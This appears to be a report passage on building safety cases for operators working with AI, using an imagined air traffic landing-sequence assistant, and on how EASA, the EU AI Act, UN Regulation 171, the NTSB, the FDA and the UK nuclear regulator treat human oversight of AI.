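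Finally, a developer may update the AI after the study. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of a mammography AI, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. Under MASAI's rules, the update would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but would hardly change the share of interval cancers sent to them.

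MASAI's researchers planned for this by storing the trial's mammograms so they can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. The comparison shows how the AI's output has changed, but not how radiologists will react to it. A hospital could find the stored cases on which the two versions disagree and ask a group of radiologists to read them with the new version. If the radiologists miss more cancers on these cases than they did with the old version, the hospital can keep using the old one while it investigates.

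## How is a safety case for a human-AI team built?

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move away from detailed rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the organisation that builds or runs the system decides how to meet the goal and argues that it has done so.

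For a human-AI team, part of the safety argument concerns what operators will do. The people writing it need to find out how the operator and the AI could fail together before they decide what to claim. Larwood and colleagues created the imagined landing-sequence assistant to demonstrate one way of doing this.

### Where the controller and the assistant meet

The method has five steps, and the paper concentrates on steps 2 to 4:

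1. Draw the activities of the person and the AI side by side.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The drawing uses the OODA model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). When an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, the controller observes the traffic, works out what it means (orients), decides where the aircraft should go, and acts by instructing the pilots. The assistant runs its own loop on the flight data and displays a proposed sequence. The controller observes this proposal and either accepts it or uses a different plan. The assistant then observes the controller's decision.

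The two loops can run at different speeds. Suppose the assistant updates its sequence every 10 seconds and the controller needs 15 seconds to check one. The assistant would update each sequence before the controller finished checking it, even if every sequence was correct.

At each point of contact between person and machine, Larwood and colleagues ask whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended, and they ask six questions about the machine. The examples in this table are illustrative.

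| Property | Question | Possible failure of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response? | It does well on ordinary arrivals but poorly on emergencies |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern? | It repeatedly places small aircraft too late |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same response? | Two controllers with identical traffic see different sequences |
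| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | One aircraft slows slightly and five others change places |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report doubt? | It treats an estimated fuel figure like one the pilot has just reported |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the design domain? | It produces poor sequences when diverted flights arrive |

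None of the six questions covers whether the controller can understand the output in time, so an analyst who used only those questions could miss this failure. Larwood and colleagues add it separately, and it is the failure they trace.

### From unclear advice to misuse and disuse

After the recommendation appears, the controller has to choose between it and their own plan. If the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time, they may ignore it (disuse) or follow it anyway (misuse), as described in the first section.

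Larwood and colleagues trace the failure back to two possible causes. Traffic near the edge of the design domain may have made the assistant's output worse (a robustness failure), or small changes in the data may keep reordering the sequence (a stability failure).

Encouraging controllers to trust the assistant might reduce disuse but would probably increase misuse, whereas making the sequence steadier would reduce both. One way to steady it is hysteresis, which means keeping the displayed sequence until a new one is better by a set margin. This creates a new hazard, because the screen could keep showing the old order after a pilot declares an emergency, so the designer would have to make an exception for emergencies.

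The method needs few resources and no finished software, but Larwood and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement for established human factors or safety analysis.

### What other methods find

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how a system is controlled. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws who controls what and what feedback they receive. In the landing example, managers set staffing and procedures, controllers instruct pilots, and pilots fly the aircraft. Radar and radio provide feedback.

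The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four categories:

- The controller does not give a needed instruction, such as turning an aircraft that is short of fuel towards the runway.
- The controller gives an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances, such as turning an aircraft in when another is too close ahead.
- The controller gives the right instructions too early, too late or in the wrong order.
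- The controller ends a continuing instruction, such as a hold, too soon or leaves it in place too long.

Finally, the analyst asks why the action might have seemed right at the time. For example, the controller might believe an aircraft has 40 minutes of fuel because nobody passed on the pilot's latest report. This hazard does not involve the assistant, so an analyst who studied only the exchanges between controller and assistant could easily overlook it. The analyst could just as easily overlook a conflict between two controllers' plans.

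An STPA diagram can still leave out how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care that used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which maps how tasks vary in practice. The written procedure required nurses to have a prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, or when a doctor was too busy to write one, they sometimes gave the drug first on the understanding that the prescription would follow. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would prevent this, even in an emergency.

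SEIPS, the model that the Welsh ambulance project used, also covers the wider work system. Preston and colleagues give the example of intensive care automation that takes nurses away from the bedside and changes how they interact with patients. A diagram of only the nurse and the machine might leave out those interactions.

| Method | Where the analyst starts | What it could reveal about the landing assistant | What it could miss |
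|---|---|---|---|
| Larwood and colleagues' method | What passes between person and AI | The sequence changes faster than the controller can read it | Hazards elsewhere in the operation |
| STPA | Control actions and feedback | Nobody tells the second controller how little fuel is left | Informal practices missing from the control diagram |
| Work-system analysis (SEIPS or FRAM) | How people do the job now | Controllers warn each other by phone about diverted traffic, and the assistant might displace those calls | Detailed software faults, and habits that form only after the AI arrives |

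This comparison is based on where each method starts, not on a trial that counted the hazards analysts found with each. A sensible order would be to study the work first, draw the STPA diagram from the findings, and then apply Larwood and colleagues' questions wherever the assistant appears in the diagram.

### Turning hazards into requirements

A requirement has to be clear enough to test. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, suggest fixed sentence patterns, such as "when" followed by a trigger, the name of the system, "shall" and a response. Requirements for the landing assistant might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

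| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The sequence changes while the controller is reading it | While a controller is reviewing a sequence, the assistant shall keep it on display unless an aircraft declares an emergency |
| The controller accepts a sequence without understanding it | When the assistant proposes a change, the display shall show which aircraft move, why, and how much fuel each has |
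| The screen shows an old sequence after a data failure | If the data stop arriving, then the display shall remove the sequence within two seconds and sound an alert |
| Unusual traffic takes the assistant outside its design domain | If traffic exceeds the stated limits, then the assistant shall withdraw its recommendation and tell the controller |
| The controller cannot cope when the assistant stops | While the assistant is in use, the air traffic unit shall limit arrivals to a number that controllers have shown they can handle without it |

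The table omits "The controller shall notice wrong advice" because nobody can build or install that ability. An organisation can improve the display, training and staffing, and then measure how often controllers notice wrong advice. The safety case has to present the ability as a claim supported by evidence.

A designer can sometimes make the safety case depend less on the claim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding an AI with guards, which are simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. A guard could block any sequence that would leave an aircraft below its final fuel reserve if another sequence would avoid this. The controller would then no longer be the only protection against that error, although the guard would still depend on correct fuel data.

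### The claim tree

The top claim might be that the controller and the assistant, working together, are acceptably safe for sequencing arrivals at a named airport, within stated limits on traffic and weather. The writers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each. Many industries draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions.

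| Claim | Evidence that would support it | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant performs acceptably within its operational design domain | Tests on recorded and simulated traffic, with separate results for emergencies and diversions | The recordings may contain few emergencies |
| 2. The controller notices wrong advice | Simulator sessions with planted errors, including the other alerts a real fault would set off | Controllers may be more alert in a simulator |
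| 3. The controller has the time and authority to act | Time from the first sign of an error to a safe instruction in heavy traffic, written authority to reject advice, and confidential interviews about pressure to accept it | Managers may reward speed |
| 4. Work can continue without the assistant | Unannounced shutdowns in the simulator at the highest permitted traffic level | The airport may later accept more traffic |
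| 5. Claims 1 to 4 stay true in service | Audits of accepted advice, repeated simulator tests, incident reports, and a named person with the power to restrict use | Change may be too gradual to trigger a review |

Claims 2 and 3 need separate evidence because controllers can notice an error without correcting it in time. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's recommendations is wrong, and controllers notice 90% of these errors and correct 80% of those they notice in time. They stop 72% of the errors, so 28 in every 100,000 recommendations reach the aircraft as errors. An assessor who measured only how often controllers notice errors would have expected 10.

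The evidence for claim 2 also has to be strong enough to support the claimed miss rate. A few dozen successful trials cannot show that the rate is very low, for the statistical reasons given in the previous section.

### How much the York methods say about operators

Researchers at the University of York have developed methods for three levels of the safety argument. AMLAS covers a component built with machine learning, SACE covers an autonomous system, and the BIG argument connects both to wider social and ethical questions.

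*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for assuring a machine-learning component. They cover defining the component's role, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers complete a reusable argument pattern with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians and produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

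In an example from Habli and colleagues, an AI model for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. It did this in 35% of cases, while clinicians made such changes in 3% of the same cases. The researchers traced the hazard to the model's training, and reduced the rate to 8% by adding a penalty for large changes and giving the model information about the previous dose. This improved the AI, but a safety case for the combined system would also need to show how often clinicians would notice and reject the remaining sudden changes.

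In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to account for human oversight, and for problems such as automation bias, when deciding how safe the component has to be. For cancer screening, they say the requirements depend partly on how closely an independent clinician examines the output.

The requirement for the AI is therefore only as sound as the assumption about the operator. Suppose no more than ten wrong sequences in 100,000 may reach the aircraft. If controllers stopped 90% of errors, the assistant could err once in 1,000 recommendations, but if they stop 72%, it can err only about once in 2,800. The AMLAS argument is based on the assumption that the component's requirements are correct, which has to be proved in the safety case for the whole system. Even a perfect AMLAS case would therefore support little beyond claim 1.

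A cockpit assistant built on a language model would also need methods beyond AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

SACE applies to systems that can make decisions without direct human control. Its main argument is that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and remains safe if it leaves that context. The landing assistant is not strictly such a system, because the controller makes every decision, but many of the same analyses are useful.

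One method compares the real situation with the machine's information about it. A robot may fail to detect an object in its path, or stop for one that is not there. For a human-AI team, an analyst could add what the operator believes. For example, an aircraft may or may not be short of fuel, and the assistant and the controller may or may not each have that information, which gives eight combinations instead of four. In one of them, the assistant correctly recommends moving the aircraft forward in the queue, but the controller does not know about the fuel shortage and rejects the advice as a mistake.

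In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe how SACE and AMLAS fit together around a single loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, which they consider broadly equivalent to OODA. This loop describes only the machine, so adding Larwood and colleagues' second loop, for the person, would be useful.

SACE is more useful on takeovers. Hawkins and colleagues warn about slow takeovers, poor monitoring, lost skills, mistaken overrides and confusion over who is in control. The SACE guidance cites a figure of around 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. These points would help a safety case writer plan the evidence for claims 3 and 4. SACE does not cover assurance once a system is in service, so claim 5 needs another method.

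The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has the widest scope. It places the system and model arguments under an ethical argument about who receives the benefits, who bears the risks and whether people keep enough control. Habli and colleagues treat freedom to disagree as a safety matter because staff oversight protects less well if staff fear the consequences of contradicting an AI. The system argument also covers relying on the AI too much or too little.

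BIG therefore has a place for every claim in the tree, but its examples come from several systems, including a dressing robot, a drone and a wildfire detector. They illustrate parts of the argument, but none traces it from hazard to evidence for one operator working with one AI. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of actual AI systems. Anyone using the York methods still has to design their own tests of whether operators notice errors and can correct them.

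### Explicit doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 paper for developers of advanced AI. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, anyone can challenge any part of a safety case's argument by attaching a defeater, a claim that expresses a specific doubt. The safety case's writers must then refute the defeater with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

A defeater for claim 2 might be that controllers caught the planted errors only because they expected them. The writers could answer it by planting a single error late in a long, uneventful session. Refuted defeaters stay in the records, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

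The approach also requires that the smaller claims together prove the larger one. The five claims in the tree do not, because all of them could be true while controllers replaced correct sequences with worse ones or watched the assistant when they should have been watching the radar. The tree needs a sixth claim, that the assistant does not lead controllers to handle correct advice or their other work less safely. Researchers could support this claim by comparing controllers' overall performance with and without the assistant.

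Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assessors should accept a conclusion only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. A mathematical proof about a simple guard might come close to this standard, but evidence about people rarely will, because a new shift pattern or a more reliable AI could change how they behave. Claims about operators will therefore usually leave some risks for a named person to accept.

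Evidence for a claim also has to be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a display helps controllers notice errors. If controllers give high ratings to 90% of displays that help and 80% of displays that don't, a high rating raises the assessor's confidence only to 53%. If 90% of displays that help and 10% of displays that don't pass a test with planted errors, a pass raises it to 90%.

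Safety case writers have to justify applying experimental results to real operations. If controllers noticed 27 of 30 planted errors in a simulator, for example, the writers have to explain why controllers would also notice wrong advice at work. They might show that the simulator reproduced the workload, the alerts and the rarity of errors.

### Should confidence have a number?

Someone has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough, and a number seems to make that easier. Bloomfield and Rushby describe cautious ways of calculating one. If the smaller claims together prove the top claim, the chance that the top claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each smaller claim is false:

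Doubt about the top claim ≤ sum of the doubts about the smaller claims

If the top claim rests on six claims, each held with 95% confidence, the doubts add up to 30%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 70%. Raising that minimum to 95% would require an average doubt below 1% per claim. Multiplying the six probabilities would give 74%, but this assumes that the doubts are independent, and an unrealistic simulator could undermine several claims at once.

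They also suggest asking how bad things would be if a claim were wrong. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that controllers miss at most 3% of wrong recommendations. If nothing is known about the other 5%, the cautious assumption is that controllers would then miss all of them, which gives an overall miss rate of 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1, or about 7.9%. If the assessor is also 99% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 20%, the figure becomes 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or about 4.7%.

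Critics doubt that numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case mean much. In a 2017 paper, *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods and showed that these methods could give implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an example in which a method seemed to work, but little evidence that it would give safety engineers trustworthy answers.

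The choice of method can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an assessor has 99% confidence in each of five claims but only 50% in a sixth, that work can continue without the assistant, because nobody has tested it. The average is 91%, although confidence in the whole case cannot exceed 50%. The cautious rule gives a lower bound of 45%, but even that depends on the assessor's guess of 50% for the untested claim.

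The calculations are more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for approving a system. In this example, almost all the doubt comes from one claim, and a few simulated shutdowns would reduce that doubt more than another million tests of the AI. A rule that approved any case scoring above 90% would encourage people to adjust their guesses to pass.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and difficulty representing uncertainty. Leveson, who developed STPA, made a similar criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe.

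The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force Nimrod that was lost in Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise that missed serious dangers.

One defence of safety cases comes from Habli and colleagues, who accept that the cases can become bureaucratic but attribute this to a failure to adopt the way of thinking behind them. This defence is weak by itself, because an assessor cannot easily tell from a document how its writers were thinking.

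Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more practical answer, which is to use defeaters, independent reviewers and a counter-case arguing that the system is not safe enough. Leveson's STPA can supply material for a counter-case, so it can be used alongside a safety case. For the landing assistant, the writer of the counter-case might argue that controllers will accept wrong advice in heavy traffic, then look for the conditions that make this most likely. The writer should be from outside the team seeking approval, since people who write their own objections may choose ones they can answer.

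The counter-case should concentrate on assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements and to the hazard analysis and organisations behind them, and cite the 737 MAX crashes as an extreme example. An independent critic of Boeing's assumptions could have asked what else the pilots would see, hear and feel when a sensor failed. With an explicit argument, the critic would at least have had a particular claim to attack.

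These replies describe ways to reduce confirmation bias, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases mostly because the approach seems sensible, and that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation. Researchers could test whether writing a counter-case helps by giving several teams the same flawed design, asking only some of them to write one, and counting how many of the known flaws each team finds.

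### When to reopen the case

A safety case applies to a particular version of the system in particular conditions. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a way of developing systems around an assurance case that evolves with them, with some of the checking moved into operation. Its worked example is an autonomous underwater vehicle. For the landing assistant, these changes should reopen the case:

- The developer retrains the AI or changes the data it receives. Claim 1 needs new tests, and so does claim 2, because controllers may no longer know where the assistant is weak. This applies even if its accuracy has improved.
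- The display, alerts or explanations change. Claims 2 and 3 depend on what controllers can see and how quickly they can understand it.
- The airport changes its runways, traffic limits or mix of aircraft. The assistant may leave its design domain, and controllers may no longer be able to manage without it.
- Managers change staffing, training, targets or the rules for rejecting advice. The software is the same, but the evidence for claims 2 to 4 may no longer apply.
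- Audits, repeated tests or incidents contradict an assumption, or a similar system fails elsewhere. The writers should record this as a defeater and answer it.

The organisation should decide in advance what happens while the case is open. For example, if controllers caught 90% of planted errors at approval, the organisation might stop using the assistant in heavy traffic once the rate falls below 80%. Without such a rule, managers would have to choose between safety and punctuality when the airport was already busy.

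Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision to change the system could do before anyone detected it, and whether the organisation could recover. An air traffic unit could approve a new version for use in light traffic, with the old one ready to restore, on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent change at the busiest hours.

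## What do regulators require?

A safety case can use any evidence its writers can justify, but regulators decide what evidence is required. Few binding rules deal specifically with operators who work with AI. EASA's detailed requirements are still proposals, and the EU has postponed the part of its AI law that covers human oversight. The United Nations has written new rules for driver assistance, while US medical regulators and the UK nuclear regulator mostly apply rules written before current AI.

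### Existing aviation rules

EASA's certification standard for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, already covers human error in the cockpit. Equipment must help the crew manage the errors they are likely to make in service, "assuming the flight crew is acting in good faith". EASA's guidance on the standard treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict, so manufacturers follow design principles instead of demonstrating an error rate. EASA considers the standard a sound starting point for Level 1 AI.

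Air traffic control has weaker rules. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the safety assessment of a change must cover the people it affects as well as the equipment and procedures. But EASA notes that the regulation does not require equipment designers to consider human factors. The developer of the landing-sequence assistant would therefore have only voluntary methods from European research programmes for designing it to suit controllers.

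### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025 in a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), which is a draft for public comment. EASA presents the draft as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in the EU. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual fields of aviation, and neither proposal is binding yet.

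*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog summary by the 120mAGL Editorial Team, reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in use. Applicants grade each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), and the grade helps determine how much assurance the AI needs. If an applicant lowers the grade because the pilot is expected to catch the failure, that assumption may go untested, as happened with MCAS.

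In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which is guidance, not law. The consultation ended on 12 August, and EASA still lists the document as a proposal. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two new forms of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system monitors instead of a person.

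EASA intends delegated oversight to satisfy the EU AI Act, but it may not, because Article 14 of the Act refers to oversight by "natural persons". Pilots' associations are also likely to object to delegated oversight. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) calls for humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations.

The draft also raises the idea of lowering an AI's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the AI makes operations safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. The change could encourage better evidence, because to qualify, an applicant would presumably have to measure the combined system, including any errors that the AI leads operators to make.

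### What an explanation has to do

The objectives below come from Issue 2 of the concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA based its rulemaking on that issue, according to the terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The final rules may differ. The objectives on explanations apply from Level 1B upwards, so they would cover the landing-sequence assistant.

**Relevance (EXP-12).** An explanation is relevant if the operator can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate. EASA suggests including the AI's goal, the factors it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. The assistant might show that it moved an aircraft forward because the pilot reported low fuel two minutes ago, and that two other flights will each lose three minutes. A controller could check each of these facts. A test showing that controllers rejected more wrong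 sequences with the explanation than without it would be the most convincing evidence of compliance, but EASA does not ask for such a test.

**Level of detail (EXP-13).** The developer sets the amount of detail in explanations according to the task, the situation, and the operator's expertise and general trust in the system. Short explanations suit urgent situations. EASA suggests that operators who trust the system may accept less detail, while those who do not may want more before they accept its decisions. Trust is a more doubtful criterion than the others, because a developer who followed this advice would give the least information to operators who trust the AI too much, who most need to check it.

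Under EASA's EXP-15 and EXP-16, the developer decides when each explanation appears and lets the operator ask for more. For example, an AI that is about to lower the landing gear should tell the crew first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations. The operator then has to rely on what they learned about the AI in training, so a safety case cannot count the explanation as protection in those situations.

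EASA also expects explanations to be valid (EXP-17), but suggests no way of showing this. This matters because a persuasive explanation may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Under EXP-19, the operator must learn about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. This is easier to test because it can be measured in a simulator.

### Teaming, errors and over-reliance

Most of EASA's teaming objectives apply only to Level 2B, where the operator and the AI can redistribute tasks. The table lists some of these objectives, with the evidence or design features EASA suggests.

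| Objective | What it calls for | What would count towards compliance |
|---|---|---|
| HF-03 | Operator and AI share an understanding of the situation | User trials that compare the AI's picture of the situation with the operator's |
| HF-04 | The AI requests a cross-check when procedures require one | The operator gets the information in time to intervene |
| HF-05 | The AI proposes a better plan when the operator's is weak, and handles a rejection | The display compares outcomes such as time, workload and distance |
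| HF-07 | The AI detects poor decisions in urgent situations and alerts the operator | The alert leaves enough time to act |
| HF-26 | The design causes as few operator errors as possible | Analysis of likely errors, and tests with a broad range of users |
| HF-27 | Operator and AI make as few teamwork errors as possible | Clear task allocation, and cross-checks at least as effective as those between two people |
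| HF-28 to HF-30 | The AI tolerates operators' errors, helps to detect them and reports them | Input checks, error messages and error logs |

The comparison with two people in HF-27 is unusually concrete. An applicant who wanted to replace one of two pilots with an AI could plant the same errors in flights with two pilots and in flights with one pilot and the AI, then count how many each team caught. EASA does not prescribe this test. Matching two people may also be a low standard, because pairs of students in Skitka's experiment caught no more of the aid's errors than students working alone.

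EASA expects over-reliance to grow as AI becomes more dependable, and errors of commission to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to Level 2B. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA has also moved over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human factors objectives. This is sensible because designers can influence over-reliance through the display, the alerts and the division of tasks.

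The suggested methods for HF-28 to HF-30 mostly deal with wrong inputs, such as text in a field meant for numbers. They would not detect a controller who presses the correct button to accept a wrong sequence. An applicant could study that error under HF-26 or HF-27, but neither sets a limit on how many of the AI's errors operators may miss.

EASA's objectives on data are more demanding. Developers should provide a way to record the AI's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the operator (EXP-09). The airline or air traffic unit would use the data to monitor safety, the developer to look for problems in service, and accident investigators to establish when cooperation between operator and AI broke down. The cars in the BlueCruise crashes kept too little data for this.

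### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding EU law, but its duties apply in stages. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk and the context, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
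- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The developer builds some of these measures into the system and identifies others for the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the developer might show which symptoms determined the ranking, and the hospital might give nurses written authority to change it.

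The wording on automation bias is weak because it concerns whether nurses know that they may rely on the system too much, not whether they catch its errors. Training can teach nurses about this risk without removing the bias, as the trial of physicians trained to use AI in Pakistan suggests.

These duties do not apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval of changes to the Act in June. The National Law Review reported in July that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage and road traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products.

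Article 14 does not apply directly to an AI system in an aircraft, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is the first step in doing so, so the dates above are not a deadline for cockpit systems. The Act treats cars in a similar way, through the law on vehicle approval.

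### UN Regulation 171 and Tesla's approval

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024 and binds manufacturers who seek approval under it. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and eventually stop if the driver still does not respond. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and mode confusion, and report safety-critical events after the cars go on sale.

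The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation in April 2026. Popa reports that the assessment took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests, as EU rules allow.

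The safety assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024, so outsiders cannot check how RDW tested the driver monitor. The confidentiality became more controversial in September, when Krishnamoorthi asked US regulators whether the monitor works if a driver wears sunglasses or covers the camera.

There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. Publishing the full file could reveal trade secrets or show drivers how to defeat the monitor, and RDW has seen the evidence that the public has not. But six countries now depend on one authority's judgement. RDW could publish the monitor's detection rates for phones, sunglasses and closed eyes without releasing Tesla's software.

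The published figures cover far too short a distance to show that the system prevents deaths. Even if the cars had no serious crash in 1.6 million kilometres, the 95% upper bound on the serious crash rate would be about one per 530,000 kilometres, while Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million kilometres. The figures also do not show how attentive owners will be after a year of use, and the quiz tests only what drivers know at the start.

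### The NTSB's recommendations

The United States has no federal standard that requires driver monitoring in cars with partial automation. On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford after the BlueCruise crashes. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot make rules, so it could only ask for replies within 90 days.

It asked NHTSA to make three things compulsory in new cars with partial automation:

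- driver monitors with the same improvements that it recommended to Ford, such as adding up short glances away
- automatic notification of the manufacturer after a reportable crash
- records of driver alerts, system faults, and when the automation was available and in use.

It also repeated an earlier recommendation to require technology that detects drunk drivers and prevents or limits their driving. More broadly, it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how manufacturers should combine automation with driver monitoring, automatic braking and speed limits, including a maximum speed for the automation based on what the whole system can do. In San Antonio, such a limit might have kept the Ford to speeds at which it still slowed for stationary vehicles.

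In the same letters, the NTSB closed five earlier recommendations and replaced them with the new ones. It rated the response unacceptable for the three from 2017, on recording and reporting automation data, and acceptable for the two from 2020, on driver-monitoring standards. Until NHTSA makes rules, the main federal duty specific to these systems is to report certain crashes.

### Medical devices in the United States

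US law treats some clinical decision support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its nonbinding guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

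The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons, not on whether they do or whether reviewing them helps. Software that provides citations could therefore meet the condition and still mislead clinicians, as Chanda and colleagues' study suggests.

For software that is a medical device, the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends testing the final design with at least 15 people from each distinct user group. Participants perform the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic conditions. The developer then investigates every error and near miss.

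Testing the software with 15 clinicians is a good way to find design faults, but it cannot show that errors are rare. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. The developer also has to treat "recognise a wrong AI result" as a critical task, or the test may cover only whether clinicians can operate the software.

The FDA's binding rules for some radiology software come closer to requiring a test of the human-AI team. Developers of software that both detects and helps diagnose suspicious findings must show that clinicians read images better with it than without it. A product can pass even if clinicians miss most of its errors, as long as their overall performance improves.

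### Nuclear power in the United Kingdom

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no separate rules for AI. Licence conditions require each nuclear site to have an adequate safety case, which inspectors judge using ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. Under these principles, safety should depend as little as possible on human action. Where the safety case does depend on operators, the licensee must analyse their tasks, the time they have and how reliably they can act.

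Under the principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes should generally have automatic protection. A developer could not use an AI adviser to justify relying on a control room operator to handle such a fault without it. The developer would have to provide the automatic protection first and treat the operator's help as an addition.

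In a joint project with the Environment Agency, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tested how companies might make a safety case for AI. In 2024, ONR also published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* with the US and Canadian nuclear regulators. The paper advises developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has, how serious its failure would be and how people will work with it. It creates no new duties and sets no test for operators who use AI.

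### Does anyone have to show that oversight works?

Ben Green raised the main objection to rules requiring human oversight in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies can make a flawed system seem safe. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

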